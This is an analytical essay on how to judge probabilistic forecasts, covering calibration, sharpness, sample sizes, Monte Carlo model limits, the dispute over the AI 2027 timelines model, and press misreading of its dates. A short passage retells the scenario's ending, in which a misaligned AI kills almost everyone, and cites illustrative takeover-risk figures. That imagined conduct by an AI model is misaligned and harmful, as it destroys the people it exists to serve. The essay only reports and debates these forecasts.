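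A simpler check is coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside a stated interval. The range from the 10th to the 90th percentile should contain 80% of outcomes. But coverage can hide a bias, because it is still 80% when 20% of outcomes come later than the interval and none come earlier.

Even uniform positions can hide large differences between forecasters. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, demonstrated this with a simulation. On each of 10,000 occasions, a computer drew a number to represent the current weather, then drew an outcome from a bell curve centred on that number. They scored four forecasters:

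- The ideal forecaster sees the current weather and states the correct bell curve.
- The climatological forecaster ignores the current weather and always states the long-run distribution of outcomes.
- The unfocused forecaster mixes the correct curve with a copy of it that is shifted up or down at random.
- Hamill's forecaster, named after a meteorologist who devised a similar example, passes each job at random to one of three assistants. One forecasts too high, one too low, and one too wide a range.

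| Forecaster | Outcomes inside the 90% interval | Average width of the interval | Average penalty (CRPS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 90.0% | 3.29 | 0.56 |
| Hamill's | 89.5% | 3.62 | 0.61 |
| Unfocused | 90.1% | 3.68 | 0.63 |
| Climatological | 90.7% | 4.65 | 0.78 |

All four forecasters had nearly flat histograms and nearly perfect coverage, although every forecast from Hamill's assistants was wrong. Only the width of the intervals and the penalties distinguished the forecasters.

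The penalty in the last column is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, which extends the Brier score to quantities. A forecast of a date implies a probability that the event will happen by each possible deadline, such as the end of 2027 or the end of 2028. The CRPS adds up the Brier penalties for all these deadlines. It is a proper score and has the same unit as the forecast. If a forecaster names a single date with certainty, the CRPS is the time between that date and the event.

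Sharpness is how concentrated a forecast is, measured by the width of its intervals. Readers can judge sharpness as soon as a forecast is published, but they also need the outcomes to judge calibration. Gneiting and colleagues recommend "maximizing the sharpness of the predictive distributions subject to calibration". Calibration comes first because a forecaster can make any forecast sharper just by narrowing it. Kokotajlo's range from the 10th to the 90th percentile spans a little over three years, and Lifland's spans 43 years. Kokotajlo's forecast is far more useful than Lifland's if it is calibrated, but nobody can yet say whether it is.

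Statisticians have had some trouble justifying this recommendation. Gneiting and colleagues conjectured that the sharpest calibrated forecast would be the ideal one, but found that uniform positions were too weak a test of calibration, because they could construct forecasts that passed it and were narrower than the true distributions. Pal (2009) proved a weak version of the conjecture in *On a conjectured sharpness principle for probabilistic forecasting with calibration*. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020) uses a stricter definition of calibration, in which the outcomes that follow each particular forecast must match its distribution. Among forecasts that meet this definition, the sharpest has the best score.

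*Cross-calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2015) notes that some statisticians doubt sharpness needs to be a separate criterion. A proper score already rewards both calibration and sharpness, so it is enough for choosing between forecasters. Measuring the two separately helps show why a forecaster scored badly.

### Why calibration alone proves little

Foster and Vohra give an example in which rainy and dry days alternate forever. A forecaster who says 50% every day is calibrated. A second, who says 0% before each dry day and 100% before each rainy one, is also calibrated. A third, who says 10% before each dry day and 90% before each rainy one, is miscalibrated by ten percentage points every day. Yet the third has a better Brier score than the first (0.01 against 0.25) and is more useful to someone deciding whether to take an umbrella, because the first gives the same forecast every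 day.

Forecasters can't establish their own calibration by reasoning carefully, either. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, Dawid (1982) proved that forecasters must be certain of being calibrated in the long run if their beliefs obey the laws of probability and they learn each day whether the previous day's forecast came true. This holds for all days together and for any endless series of days, such as every day after a wet day, if the forecaster chooses each day before knowing its outcome.

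The theorem describes the forecaster's belief, which can be wrong. In a comment on Dawid's paper, the statistician Joseph Kadane gave the example of someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day. These beliefs are consistent with each other, but they will soon prove wrong.

Dawid found the result troubling. If events that a forecaster gives a 90% chance keep happening 75% of the time, the sensible response is to start saying 75%. But a forecaster who had given miscalibration a probability of zero would have to dismiss any amount of this evidence as bad luck. Dawid concluded that forecasters should treat their probabilities as tentatively as the output of a statistical program and revise them when they fail, even though this breaks the rules of consistency.

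Dawid doubted, but did not rule out, that some set of beliefs could stay calibrated whatever happened. Oakes (1985) showed in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* that none could. The argument uses an imaginary opponent who controls the weather and knows how the forecaster reasons. When the forecast is 50% or lower, the opponent sets the true chance of rain 50 percentage points above it. When the forecast p is above 50%, the opponent sets the true chance to 1 − p. It then rains on 80% of days with a 30% forecast and on 10% of days with a 90% forecast, and no forecast matches the frequency of rain.

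The opponent can prevent calibration because the forecasts are predictable. Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster who picks forecasts partly at random can become calibrated on any sequence of events. The opponent may know the forecaster's method and all past forecasts, but must choose each day's weather without knowing that day's random draw.

Foster and Vohra's later survey gives a short proof. Suppose the forecaster may use only whole percentages, and the opponent has to reveal a strategy first. The forecaster could then work out the chance of rain each day and round it to the nearest percent, which would give almost perfect calibration over a long enough period. The minimax theorem implies that, in a finite game where one player's loss is the other's gain, a player who can randomise can guarantee the same average result without seeing the opponent's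 strategy. So some randomised forecasting method must be almost perfectly calibrated against every opponent.

A forecaster could use this method without knowing any meteorology, so even a long, well-calibrated record does not prove knowledge. The method needs a long series of outcomes, so nobody could use it to fake a record on the arrival of Automated Coder.

More elaborate tests have the same weakness. The economist Alvaro Sandroni considered tests that end after a fixed number of forecasts and almost always pass a forecaster who knows the true probabilities. A forecaster who knows nothing about those probabilities but knows how the test works can also pass any such test, again by randomising.

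Comparing forecasters gets around much of this problem. Foster and Vohra describe proper scores as good for comparing two forecasters but not for validating one alone. Another method, cross-calibration, checks each forecaster's record separately for each probability a rival gave. Someone who always forecast the 44% base rate would pass an ordinary calibration test on the 100 events in the reliability table. But they would fail cross-calibration, because only 10% of the events happened on the 40 occasions when the rival said 10%.

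### How many outcomes a test needs

Gneiting and colleagues also compared three methods of forecasting wind speed two hours ahead at a wind farm in the north-western United States. Over seven months, they checked each method's forecasts against 5,136 outcomes. Forecasts about AI can be checked against far fewer outcomes, which limits how much anyone can learn about their calibration.

Suppose that a forecaster's 90% events really happen 75% of the time. Out of 40 independent events, a calibrated forecaster would expect 36 to happen, with a standard deviation of 1.9. A conventional test that wrongly accuses a calibrated forecaster 5% of the time would raise the alarm if about 32 or fewer happened. The overconfident forecaster expects 30, with a standard deviation of 2.7, and so has about an 80% chance of failing the test. The general formula for the number of questions is

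n = (1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.84 × √(0.75 × 0.25))² / (0.9 − 0.75)² ≈ 40

where 1.96 corresponds to the 5% false-alarm rate, split between too many and too few events, and 0.84 to the 80% chance of detection. Smaller errors are much harder to find. If the events happened 85% of the time, the test would need about 316 questions.

These numbers apply to each row of a reliability table. The 90% row in the earlier example has 40 forecasts, just enough for a test. The 50% row is weak evidence of calibration, even though exactly 10 of its 20 events happened. A forecaster whose 50% events happened 65% of the time would still pass more often than not, by getting between 6 and 14 events out of 20.

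The formula also assumes that the outcomes are independent. If they aren't, even a consistent forecaster who gets no feedback may have no reason to expect good calibration. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) proved this in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* for groups of events that the forecaster regards as interchangeable. For example, a forecaster might believe that ten AI milestones will all happen if computing power keeps growing, and that none will happen otherwise. If they think growth has a 90% chance of continuing, they will give each milestone a 90% chance too. These forecasts are consistent, but the forecaster expects the observed frequency to be either 100% or 0%, never 90%.

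Outcomes are rarely tied together so tightly, but even weak ties matter. If every pair of outcomes has a correlation of r, then n questions provide as much information about the average as this many independent ones:

effective sample = n / (1 + r(n − 1))

With a correlation of 0.2, 10 questions are equivalent to 3.6 independent ones, 40 to 4.5, and 1,000 to 4.98. The effective sample cannot exceed 1/0.2 = 5, so no number of questions could distinguish 90% from 75%. With a correlation of 0.01, 66 questions would be enough.

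The correlation between AI outcomes is unknown but unlikely to be close to zero. If progress is faster than expected, benchmark scores, revenue and coding uplift will probably all exceed their forecasts. Spreading questions across unrelated topics helps more than adding questions on the same topics. If 100 questions covered 20 unrelated topics, with a correlation of 0.2 only within each topic, they would be worth 56 independent questions instead of 4.8. However, 20 unrelated topics are hard to find within AI, and good calibration on elections and football might not carry over to AI.

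Repeated forecasts of the same thing also overlap. When Lafond, Bailey and colleagues tested cost forecasts for 51 technologies in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), they allowed for this by simulating data with similar overlaps.

### Scoring a date before it arrives

We can start to score a forecast that an event will probably happen in the 2030s before that decade arrives, because the forecast also implies a probability for each earlier deadline, and every deadline that passes provides some evidence.

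Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 40% chance of happening by the end of 2026, another gives it 10%, and it does not happen. The first gave this result a 60% chance and the second gave it 90%, so the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the result favours one forecaster over the other, is 0.6/0.9, or two to three. Someone who had thought the two equally likely to be right should now give the first a 40% chance of being right and the second 60%. If the event had happened, the evidence would have been much stronger, with a ratio of 0.4/0.1, or four to one, and the first forecaster's chance of being right would have risen to 80%.

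When an event has missed several deadlines, the ratio for the latest one already accounts for the earlier ones. Suppose the two forecasters gave 80% and 30% for the event happening by the end of 2028, and it still has not happened. The ratio is now 0.2/0.7, or 0.29. Multiplying this by the earlier 0.6/0.9 would count the first two years twice, because an event that has not happened by the end of 2028 cannot have happened by the end of 2026.

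The same calculation shows when results will start to favour one of the AI Futures Project's August forecasts over another. Kokotajlo and Halstead both gave a 10% chance of Automated Coder by January 2027, so if it hasn't arrived by then, that will not favour either of them. If it hasn't arrived by April 2030, and nobody has slowed AI development, Kokotajlo will have given that result a 10% chance and Lifland a little under 50%. That ratio of about one to five would be substantial evidence for Lifland's forecast over Kokotajlo's. It would not show that Lifland was calibrated, because a likelihood ratio only compares forecasters, and both could be badly wrong.

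Each time a deadline passes without the event, the forecaster who gave the lowest probability of it happening by then gets the best score. Someone who says that Automated Coder will never arrive has a perfect score so far, and will keep that score until Automated Coder arrives. Interim scores therefore can't show whether a long-range forecast is good. Researchers have looked for substitutes for the missing outcomes, such as reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting one another's answers.

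Scoring only the questions that already have answers can make a calibrated forecaster look far too cautious. Suppose 100 milestones each have a 50% chance of arriving by 2040, and 20 have arrived by 2030. The answer for each milestone becomes "yes" as soon as it arrives, but can't be "no" until 2040. In 2030 all 20 available answers are therefore "yes", although the forecasterPut each probability at 50%. To avoid this, forecasters can also state probabilities for 2028 and 2030, and score all 100 milestones on each of those dates.

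## Why the spread of a simulation is not yet a probability

A Monte Carlo curve shows how uncertain a date would be, given the modeller's uncertainty about the inputs, if the equations were exactly right. If 70% of the runs reach Automated Coder by January 2030, reading that share as the chance that Automated Coder will arrive by then assumes that the model's structure is perfect, as Thompson and Smith (2019) point out in *Escape from model-land*. They use "model-land" to mean the imaginary world in which the equations hold and a share of runs is a probability.

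Running the simulation more often does not turn its results into real-world probabilities. A thousand runs estimate the share with a given outcome to within about three percentage points, and a million to within a tenth of a point, but both estimate the same number, which describes only the model. That number leaves out structural uncertainty (the chance that the equations are wrong), mistakes in the code, connections between inputs that the sampling ignores, and events that the model does not contain.

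### How inputs combine

Correlation between inputs can greatly widen or narrow a forecast without moving its median. The imaginary forecaster's three present uplifts and three doubling times gave nine equally likely waits, only one of them shorter than a year. Evidence for both inputs comes partly from surveys of Anthropic's staff. If the forecaster assumes the surveys are either right about both inputs or wrong about both, the high uplift always goes with the fast doubling and the low uplift with the slow one. That leaves three equally likely waits of 9, 21 and 46 months. The median is still 21 months, but the chance of Automated Coder within a year rises from 11% to 33%. If high uplift went with slow doubling instead, the waits would be 19, 21 and 23 months, and the forecaster would seem almost certain of the date.

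A single run with the median "best guess" for every input can also give a different date from the simulation's median. Suppose a milestone needs 6, 10 or 14 doublings, and each doubling takes 4, 6 or 9 months, all equally likely. The median inputs give 10 × 6 = 60 months, but the nine possible waits are 24, 36, 40, 54, 56, 60, 84, 90 and 126 months, so the median wait is 56. When steps are added together, the simulation's median can instead be later than the single run. If a milestone takes two steps in a row, and each is equally likely to last 3, 6 or 12 months, the median inputs give 12 months but the median total is 15.

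### A curve that reaches infinity

The best-documented dispute over such a simulation concerns the model that the AI Futures Project published with *AI 2027* in April 2025. The model forecast when a superhuman coder would arrive, meaning an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. This is a slightly harder milestone than Automated Coder. In June 2025 a physicist writing as titotal published a long critique of the model and its code. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2025) answered it point by point that December in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*.

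Most of the argument was about the simpler of the model's two versions, which extended METR's trend in time horizon. The horizon started at 15 minutes, for tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, and the median doubling time was 4.5 months. In Lifland's version, 45% of the runs assumed that growth was superexponential, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. Another 10% assumed that doublings got slower, and the rest kept the doubling time constant. The model also sped up growth in every run to account for AI helping with AI research.

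The superexponential runs have an odd property. If the first doubling takes D months and each later one takes r times as long as the one before, then

time for n doublings = D × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

With D = 4.5 and r = 0.9, the total time cannot exceed 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months, however many doublings are needed. After 45 months the time horizon is infinite, even before AI has sped up any research.

| Doublings needed | Growth in time horizon | Months at a constant doubling time | Months if each doubling is 10% shorter |
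|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | About a thousandfold | 45 | 29 |
| 20 | About a millionfold | 90 | 40 |
| 40 | About a trillionfold | 180 | 44 |

titotal objected that the starting point therefore hardly matters. A reader had tested this by cutting the initial horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, which is 60 billion times shorter. The median date moved to 2035, but the single most likely date was still in mid-2026.

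Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that nobody should change the starting horizon on its own. They argue that doublings get easier because the AI becomes more capable, so a less capable AI should start with a longer doubling time. An AI with a 15-nanosecond horizon is 36 doublings behind one with a 15-minute horizon. By that rule, its first doubling would take about 200 months, and it would take 166 years to reach an infinite horizon. This answers the objection well, but it means the starting horizon and the doubling time are linked, and the published code let people vary them separately.

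The reply also does not change the 45-month limit, which depends heavily on r. The original simulation set r to exactly 0.9 in every run. With r at 0.93 the limit would be 64 months, and with r at 0.85 it would be 30. An update in May 2025 let r vary. Lifland later tried to estimate r by judging how much harder long tasks are than short ones, without looking at the r values his answers implied. Those values were about 0.93 for growth from hours to weeks and 0.7 for growth from weeks to years. Lifland concluded that a constant r was too aggressive at short horizons compared with long ones, but kept it because he could not find a better curve that was as simple.

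Two arguments suggest that growth could be superexponential. The first, from METR, is that an AI that can do everything human experts can do, with at least 80% reliability, would have an infinite 80% time horizon, because it could complete tasks of any length. With a constant doubling time, the horizon would never become infinite. The second is that very long tasks depend mostly on general skills such as planning and noticing mistakes, so an AI that improves at these skills should improve at many long tasks at once. titotal doubted that this would hold for language models, which have far more examples of short tasks to learn from.

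If AI of that kind is possible, METR's argument shows that growth must eventually become superexponential, but not when or along which curve. titotal fitted two superexponential curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to METR's 11 data points. The curves matched the past about equally well, but one gave an infinite time horizon by 2030 and the other gave a time horizon of a few months. titotal then drew six curves, each with a plausible story about which data points to trust. Their dates for a superhuman coder ranged from less than a year away to never. Lifland and Kokotajlo liked this part of the critique and said it would have suited their own blog. But they rejected the conclusion that they had given superexponential growth too much weight, and said they should have given it more than 45%.

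### Uncertainty about equations

titotal's two curves show why structural uncertainty is harder to simulate than uncertainty about inputs. A parameter is a number, so a modeller can spread probability over a range of values. An equation is a function, and Thompson and Smith argue that nobody knows how to spread probability sensibly over all the functions that might be right. Lifland's weights of 45%, 45% and 10% were an attempt to do so with three families of curves. That is better than using one, but titotal's second curve, with its horizon of a few months in 2030, was in none of them.

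The mixture can also have the odd effect of making the median earlier when a modeller becomes less sure of the doubling time. If nearly all the superexponential runs finish before the others, they fill the first 45% of the distribution, and the overall median lies only a ninth of the way through the runs with a constant doubling time. Widening the range of that doubling time makes the fastest of those runs faster still, which moves the median earlier.

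Thompson and Smith work with weather and climate models, where a slightly wrong equation can do as much damage as a slightly wrong starting point. A small error in today's measurements can grow until the forecast is useless, which is called the butterfly effect. Forecasters handle it by starting many runs from slightly different measurements. A small error in the equations can also ruin a forecast, which Thompson calls the hawkmoth effect, and varying the starting point doesn't fix that. The mathematics behind the hawkmoth effect concerns chaotic systems, so it may not apply to a smooth growth curve. But if a curve goes to infinity, a small difference in its shape can also make an enormous difference to the result.

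A model also gives no probability to anything it cannot represent. Thompson and Smith cite the economic models that many central banks used before the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008. These models had no financial sector, which may have made a banking collapse impossible in them. Adding the missing part after a surprise fixes only that omission. In a milder case, the AI Futures Project updated its model in August 2026 to include the time needed to train a new AI after researchers find a better method. This made very fast takeoffs less likely, and the project expected that it had missed other such steps.

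Some omissions could matter much more. An AI safety researcher who read Lifland and Kokotajlo's reply thought superintelligence would more likely than not need at least one more breakthrough in the underlying technology. If so, the forecast should include a possibly very long wait for that breakthrough. Changing the doubling time can't represent this wait, because the horizon keeps doubling in every run.

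### A mistake worth nine months

titotal also ran the model backwards to see whether it would reproduce the past. The speed-up that AI gives to research came out at about 0.6 for 2022, which would mean that AI had been slowing research down. The authors themselves believed that it had sped research up by 3% to 30%.

The cause was a bug. In the model, AI multiplied the speed of research by about 1.1 at the start and by 8.5 when the superhuman coder arrived. Lifland had meant the part that AI adds to grow by a constant factor, from 0.1 to 7.5. Halfway there, the speed-up should have been

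1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87

but the code applied the constant growth to the whole speed-up and gave

√(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06

Fixing this moved the median date nine months later. It also made the superexponential curve fit METR's earlier measurements well, while the curve with a constant doubling time fitted the oldest ones worse. Lifland and Kokotajlo admit that the good fit was partly luck, because they had not run the model backwards before publishing it.

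The test of the research speed-up shows only that the corrected model's estimate matches what its makers and their associates believe about the past. Nobody has measured how much AI sped up research in 2022, so the authors compared that estimate with the average of six people's guesses. They collected the guesses before looking at the result, which was sensible, but the six were Lifland, Kokotajlo, a co-author of the original model and three researchers training with the project.

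The two authors also conceded a point about the model's other version, which began with the date when AI would match the best humans on RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks. The write-up showed a curve fitted to past scores, but the simulation used dates that each forecaster had set by judgement after seeing the curve. Lifland and Kokotajlo defended the use of judgement but agreed that the write-up had been unclear, and they left RE-Bench out of their next model.

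They paid $500 each to titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson. Correcting all the problems the two had found, and a few the authors had noticed themselves, moved the median of the simpler version from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

Lifland and Kokotajlo call this normal for a young field. They give the example of an earlier model by the researcher Tom Davidson, in which correcting some important inputs would bring the median for transformative AI forward from about 2040 to about 2030. This is a fair defence, but if checking a model often moves its median by years, a curve drawn before anyone has checked it should be wider by years. titotal thought that even the model's wide ranges badly understated the uncertainty. Lifland and Kokotajlo agreed to some extent, but said they also allowed for uncertainty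 outside the model.

### Adjusting the output by hand

Forecasters use judgement to allow for what a model leaves out. In April 2025 the two versions of the model, with Lifland's inputs, gave medians of August 2027 and December 2028 for the superhuman coder. Lifland's own median was 2030, mainly because he thought the omitted factors were more likely to delay the milestone than to hasten it. The corrections later moved the simpler version most of the way to his date. In August 2026 he wrote that 2030 now looked more right than December 2028, but he was judging his old forecast against newer ones, since no superhuman coder had arrived. He also moved the new model's dates later, but by less, because he and his colleagues had tested it more thoroughly.

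Halstead adjusted probabilities instead of dates, cutting the 2026 model's 70% for Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%, and its figure for January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. Halstead did not publish a calculation, but one can see what such a cut implies by treating it as a mixture. Let w be the probability that the model can be trusted:

adjusted probability = w × (model's probability) + (1 − w) × (probability if the model is wrong)

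With a 75% chance that the model is right, and a 30% chance of Automated Coder by January 2030 if it is wrong, the result is 0.75 × 70% + 0.25 × 30% = 60%. Other combinations give the same answer:

| Trust in the model | Chance by January 2030 if the model is wrong | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Not needed | 70% |
| 86% | 0% | 60% |
| 75% | 30% | 60% |
| 50% | 50% | 60% |
| 50% | 30% | 50% |

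On this reading, anyone who says 60% can have at most 86% trust in the model. The last row is for someone who thinks the model is at least as likely to be wrong as right, as the reader expecting another breakthrough does. That person and Halstead could agree on every input and still give forecasts ten percentage points apart.

The mixture makes the judgement visible but doesn't test it. A weather service can learn how far to trust its model from thousands of past forecasts, but the 2026 model was less than eight months old when Halstead adjusted it, and none of its forecasts of Automated Coder could yet be scored. The 75% and the 30% are therefore as much guesses as the inputs were.

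Climate scientists make similar corrections. In 2013 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, judged that the real global temperature in 2100 was only "likely" to fall within the range that contained 90% of its model results. The IPCC defines "likely" as a probability of at least 66%. Thompson and Smith read this as about a two-thirds chance and praise it as the kind of statement decision-makers need, because it puts a number on how far to trust the models. They also note that the correction is larger than any improvement scientists could make by refining the 90% range. In the mixture formula, a two-thirds chance means at most 74% trust in the models.

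A correction made outside the model is easy to lose. Katzav, Thompson and colleagues write in *On the appropriate and inappropriate uses of probability distributions in climate projections* (2021) that researchers who study the effects of climate change typically take their inputs from within the range of the model runs. These researchers are in effect treating that range as nearly certain, when the IPCC calls it only "likely". Anyone who copies a percentage from the AI Futures Model instead of from its authors' forecasts makes the same mistake, and gets Halstead's 70% instead of 60%.

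Adjustments do not always add caution, either. In the same month that Halstead widened the model's curve, Kokotajlo made his slightly narrower and moved it a month earlier.

### When several methods agree

Kokotajlo was more confident because coding uplift, time horizon and revenue had given similar dates for Automated Coder. A rougher method also gave a similar date. Reality seemed to be moving at about 75% of the speed described in *AI 2027*, which would put Automated Coder in mid-2027.

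Agreement between methods is good evidence when their errors are independent. Suppose each method is typically wrong by 12 months. If the errors are unrelated, the average of three methods is typically wrong by 7 months. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average is typically wrong by 11 months, which is little better than using one method.

Very close agreement can even be a warning. If three methods had unrelated errors of 12 months, their dates would fall within three months of each other only about 2% of the time. When that happens, either the methods are much more accurate than assumed or they share their errors, and we can't tell which from the agreement alone.

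Kokotajlo's three methods have a lot in common. Each estimates how capable an AI must be to count as Automated Coder, then uses the same model to calculate when AI will reach that level. If the model is wrong about the growth of computing power, all three dates shift together. Each method also needs a threshold that nobody has measured, such as the revenue a company would have when it reached the milestone. For revenue, the authors assumed growth of five to seven times a year, although Anthropic's had been growing tenfold, because they expected it to slow. That may well be right, but the same person made the same sort of judgement in the other two methods.

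Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians in August 2026 were more than two years apart, although both had the same three methods, which suggests that the forecast depends a good deal on who makes it. Part of that gap may come from their manual adjustments. A better test of whether the methods agree would have different people choose the inputs for each method, without seeing one another's inputs or results.

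Even combining models from many research groups might not make the spread a probability. Climate scientists often combine models this way, and Katzav and colleagues describe evidence that the results still cluster in the wrong place. Each group tries to build the best single model it can, so the groups share many biases and few of them explore extreme outcomes. The spread of their results measures how much the groups differ, but they could all be wrong by much more than that.

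### When a spread can be read as a probability

Thompson and Smith describe two ways out of model-land. For "weather-like" tasks, in which the same model makes many forecasts and the outcomes are soon known, modellers can check how often it is right. For "climate-like" tasks, the outcome comes long after the model has gone out of use, so modellers have to rely on expert judgement about how the model relates to the world, and should say plainly what it cannot do.

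Forecasting when Automated Coder will arrive is like forecasting the climate, even though the date may be only a few years away. It can arrive only once, and forecasters soon replace their models of it. The AI Futures Project replaced its April 2025 model that December, well before the earliest of its median dates. Forecasts of next quarter's time horizons or revenue are more like weather forecasts, because they could be checked repeatedly.

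Where a distribution has to rest on judgement, Katzav and colleagues suggest first asking whether the person presenting it believes it. If their caveats mean that they don't, the distribution fails to represent their uncertainty.

It is harder to tell whether the evidence supports that belief. Katzav and colleagues imagine two models of the Pacific climate pattern called El Niño, based on different but plausible theories, that give very different probabilities for the coming season. They think the evidence then supports no single precise probability, and that we can say only that it points both ways. They would rather not use probability distributions for the future climate at all, though they also discuss the view that careful expert judgement can justify them. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts resemble that case, since the two know each other's evidence and have argued about it for years.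 Averaging their forecasts would produce one smooth curve but hide a disagreement that the evidence has not settled.

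## How scenarios come to be read as probabilities

A scenario usually comes without a probability, so readers tend to supply their own. *AI 2027* encouraged them to supply a high one. Its title includes a year, and Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote in the introduction that their goal was "predictive accuracy". In January 2026 the press reported that the predicted date had been pushed back. The Irish Examiner wrote in *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". Inc magazine wrote in *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026) that he had predicted the end of the world for April 2027 and now expected superintelligence, an AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task, in 2034.

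As Lifland retold the scenario's plot on AXRP, AI takes over coding early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent that December. It kills almost everyone in only one of the two endings, and that happens in 2030, not April 2027. Lifland recalled that many of the scenario's authors had put the chance of a misaligned AI (one with goals that conflict with ours) killing everyone at close to 50%. His own figure is now lower.

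### The most likely year and the median

The AI Futures Project answered the articles that month in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. It objected that the Guardian, the Independent, the Daily Mirror and the Washington Post had compared the year the authors once thought most likely with a new model's output. The Washington Post had also compared that year with Kokotajlo's new median.

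Comparing medians with medians gives a smaller change. These are the two authors' median dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean an AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024, when work on the scenario began | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, when they published it | 2028 | 2031 |
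| July and August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

In the nine months after publication, Kokotajlo's median moved later by about two and a half years and Lifland's by about three and a half, both less than the seven years between 2027 and 2034. But the newspapers were right that there had been a delay. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than the group's previous model had.

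An imaginary forecast made in April 2025 shows how far apart the most likely year and the median can be:

| Year | Chance that AGI arrives in that period | Chance that it has arrived by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 4% | 4% |
| 2026 | 12% | 16% |
| 2027 | 20% | 36% |
| 2028 | 15% | 51% |
| 2029 | 11% | 62% |
| 2030 | 8% | 70% |
| 2031 to 2035 | 15% | 85% |
| Later or never | 15% | |

This forecaster's most likely year for AGI (the mode) is 2027, but they give a 64% chance that AGI will come after 2027 or not at all. Their median is December 2028. A journalist who took the mode as the old prediction and the median as the new one would report a delay of more than a year, even though the forecast had not changed.

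The median and mode also respond differently as time passes. If 2026 ends without AGI and the forecaster learns nothing else, the median moves to August 2029 but the mode is still 2027.

The mistake was repeated even after it had been corrected. In October, Voss (2026) reported in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* that Kokotajlo had moved his median from 2027 to 2034 in January. Both years are wrong, and the report was also out of date by then. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) had moved Kokotajlo's median for Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, and by August it was November 2027.

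Some critics think AI 2027 invited the confusion. One found it a little disingenuous to set the story in 2027, the most likely year, even though the lead author's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. The same critic worried that people would dismiss the whole warning once 2027 had passed.

The authors say they chose 2027 mainly because it was Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. By the time his median moved, rewriting the nearly finished story would have taken a lot of work, and 2027 was still his mode. One co-author added that any year between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles is a fair choice if the authors are open about it.

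That is a reasonable standard, but AI 2027 did not state it very openly at first. At the launch, Astral Codex Ten suggested thinking of the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning events had only about a one in five chance of moving faster. The scenario's own website called it a best guess, and the note about modes and medians was added more than seven months later. The January correction included an admission that the old medians had not been reported prominently.

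Lifland told AXRP that the title drew more attention to the date than he and his co-authors had expected. He did not entirely regret this, because many readers came to believe that AGI could arrive soon, which was part of the message. The group was more careful with the title of its next scenario, *AI 2040*. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) explained it in the launch post and called the story "a recommendation, *not* a prediction".

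### Whose date was on the website

The AI Futures Model's website initially displayed by default a run that used Lifland's median for every parameter, because Lifland was the model's first author. A note in the top left corner explained this, but the Guardian, the Independent, the Daily Mirror and the Washington Post implied that the dates were Kokotajlo's. Inc's date of 2034 probably came from the same screen, directly or through another newspaper. Lifland thought journalists had assumed the dates were Kokotajlo's because Kokotajlo was better known. The group has since made Kokotajlo's parameters the default.

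The dates on the screen came from a single run, so they were not Lifland's forecast either. He started from the medians of the full simulation and adjusted them. According to the AI Futures Project, he moved Automated Coder a year and a half later. He moved AGI a year and a half earlier because the model leaves out AI's effects on hardware research and the wider economy, which makes its takeoff too slow.

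Changing the default corrected the name, but a journalist who copies the date the page now opens with will still be reporting one run of a model as a person's forecast. Any interactive model has to display something when the page loads, and visitors naturally take it for the answer. GATE's default run, which shows 23% growth in 2027, could be misread in the same way. Showing the authors' final forecasts side by side when the page opens would make this mistake less likely.

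### How an example becomes an estimate

Researchers can also drop the caveats on numbers they borrow from others. The 75% and 40% probabilities of catastrophe in Gan's work come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of tentative proposals for slowing AI development that the group put together in about a week. One proposal is a legal limit on the risk that each company may create per month, as judged by independent assessors.

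To show how a government might set the limit, the authors imagined assessors who put the chance of an irreversible AI takeover at 75% without the limit and about 40% with it. A 40% risk divided among three companies over an 18-month takeoff comes to about 1% per company per month. The authors gave the numbers "for the sake of example" and wrote that they were "highly uncertain" about how fast a takeoff would be and how hard it is to align AI.

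Gan then used the numbers in two papers, *Agreements Have a Clock* and a companion on domestic regulation, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). The description changed along the way:

| Where the numbers appear | How the author describes them |
|---|---|
| *How to pace the US frontier* | Findings of imaginary assessors, "for the sake of example" |
| *Agreements Have a Clock*, notes on the inputs | "Judgments" by the AI Futures Project, used as illustrative inputs |
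| *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, main text | The project "estimates" that the takeoff takes 1.5 years, and its worked example puts the risk at 75% |
| *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, abstract | Results of "a calibrated scenario" |

Gan did not hide anything, and either full paper makes clear that the numbers are not measurements. But the word "judgments" goes further than the original proposal, which attributes the 75% to assessors who do not exist, even if something close to that figure may be sincerely believed. Many people will read only the abstract, where forecasters could easily misunderstand the economists' use of "calibrated".

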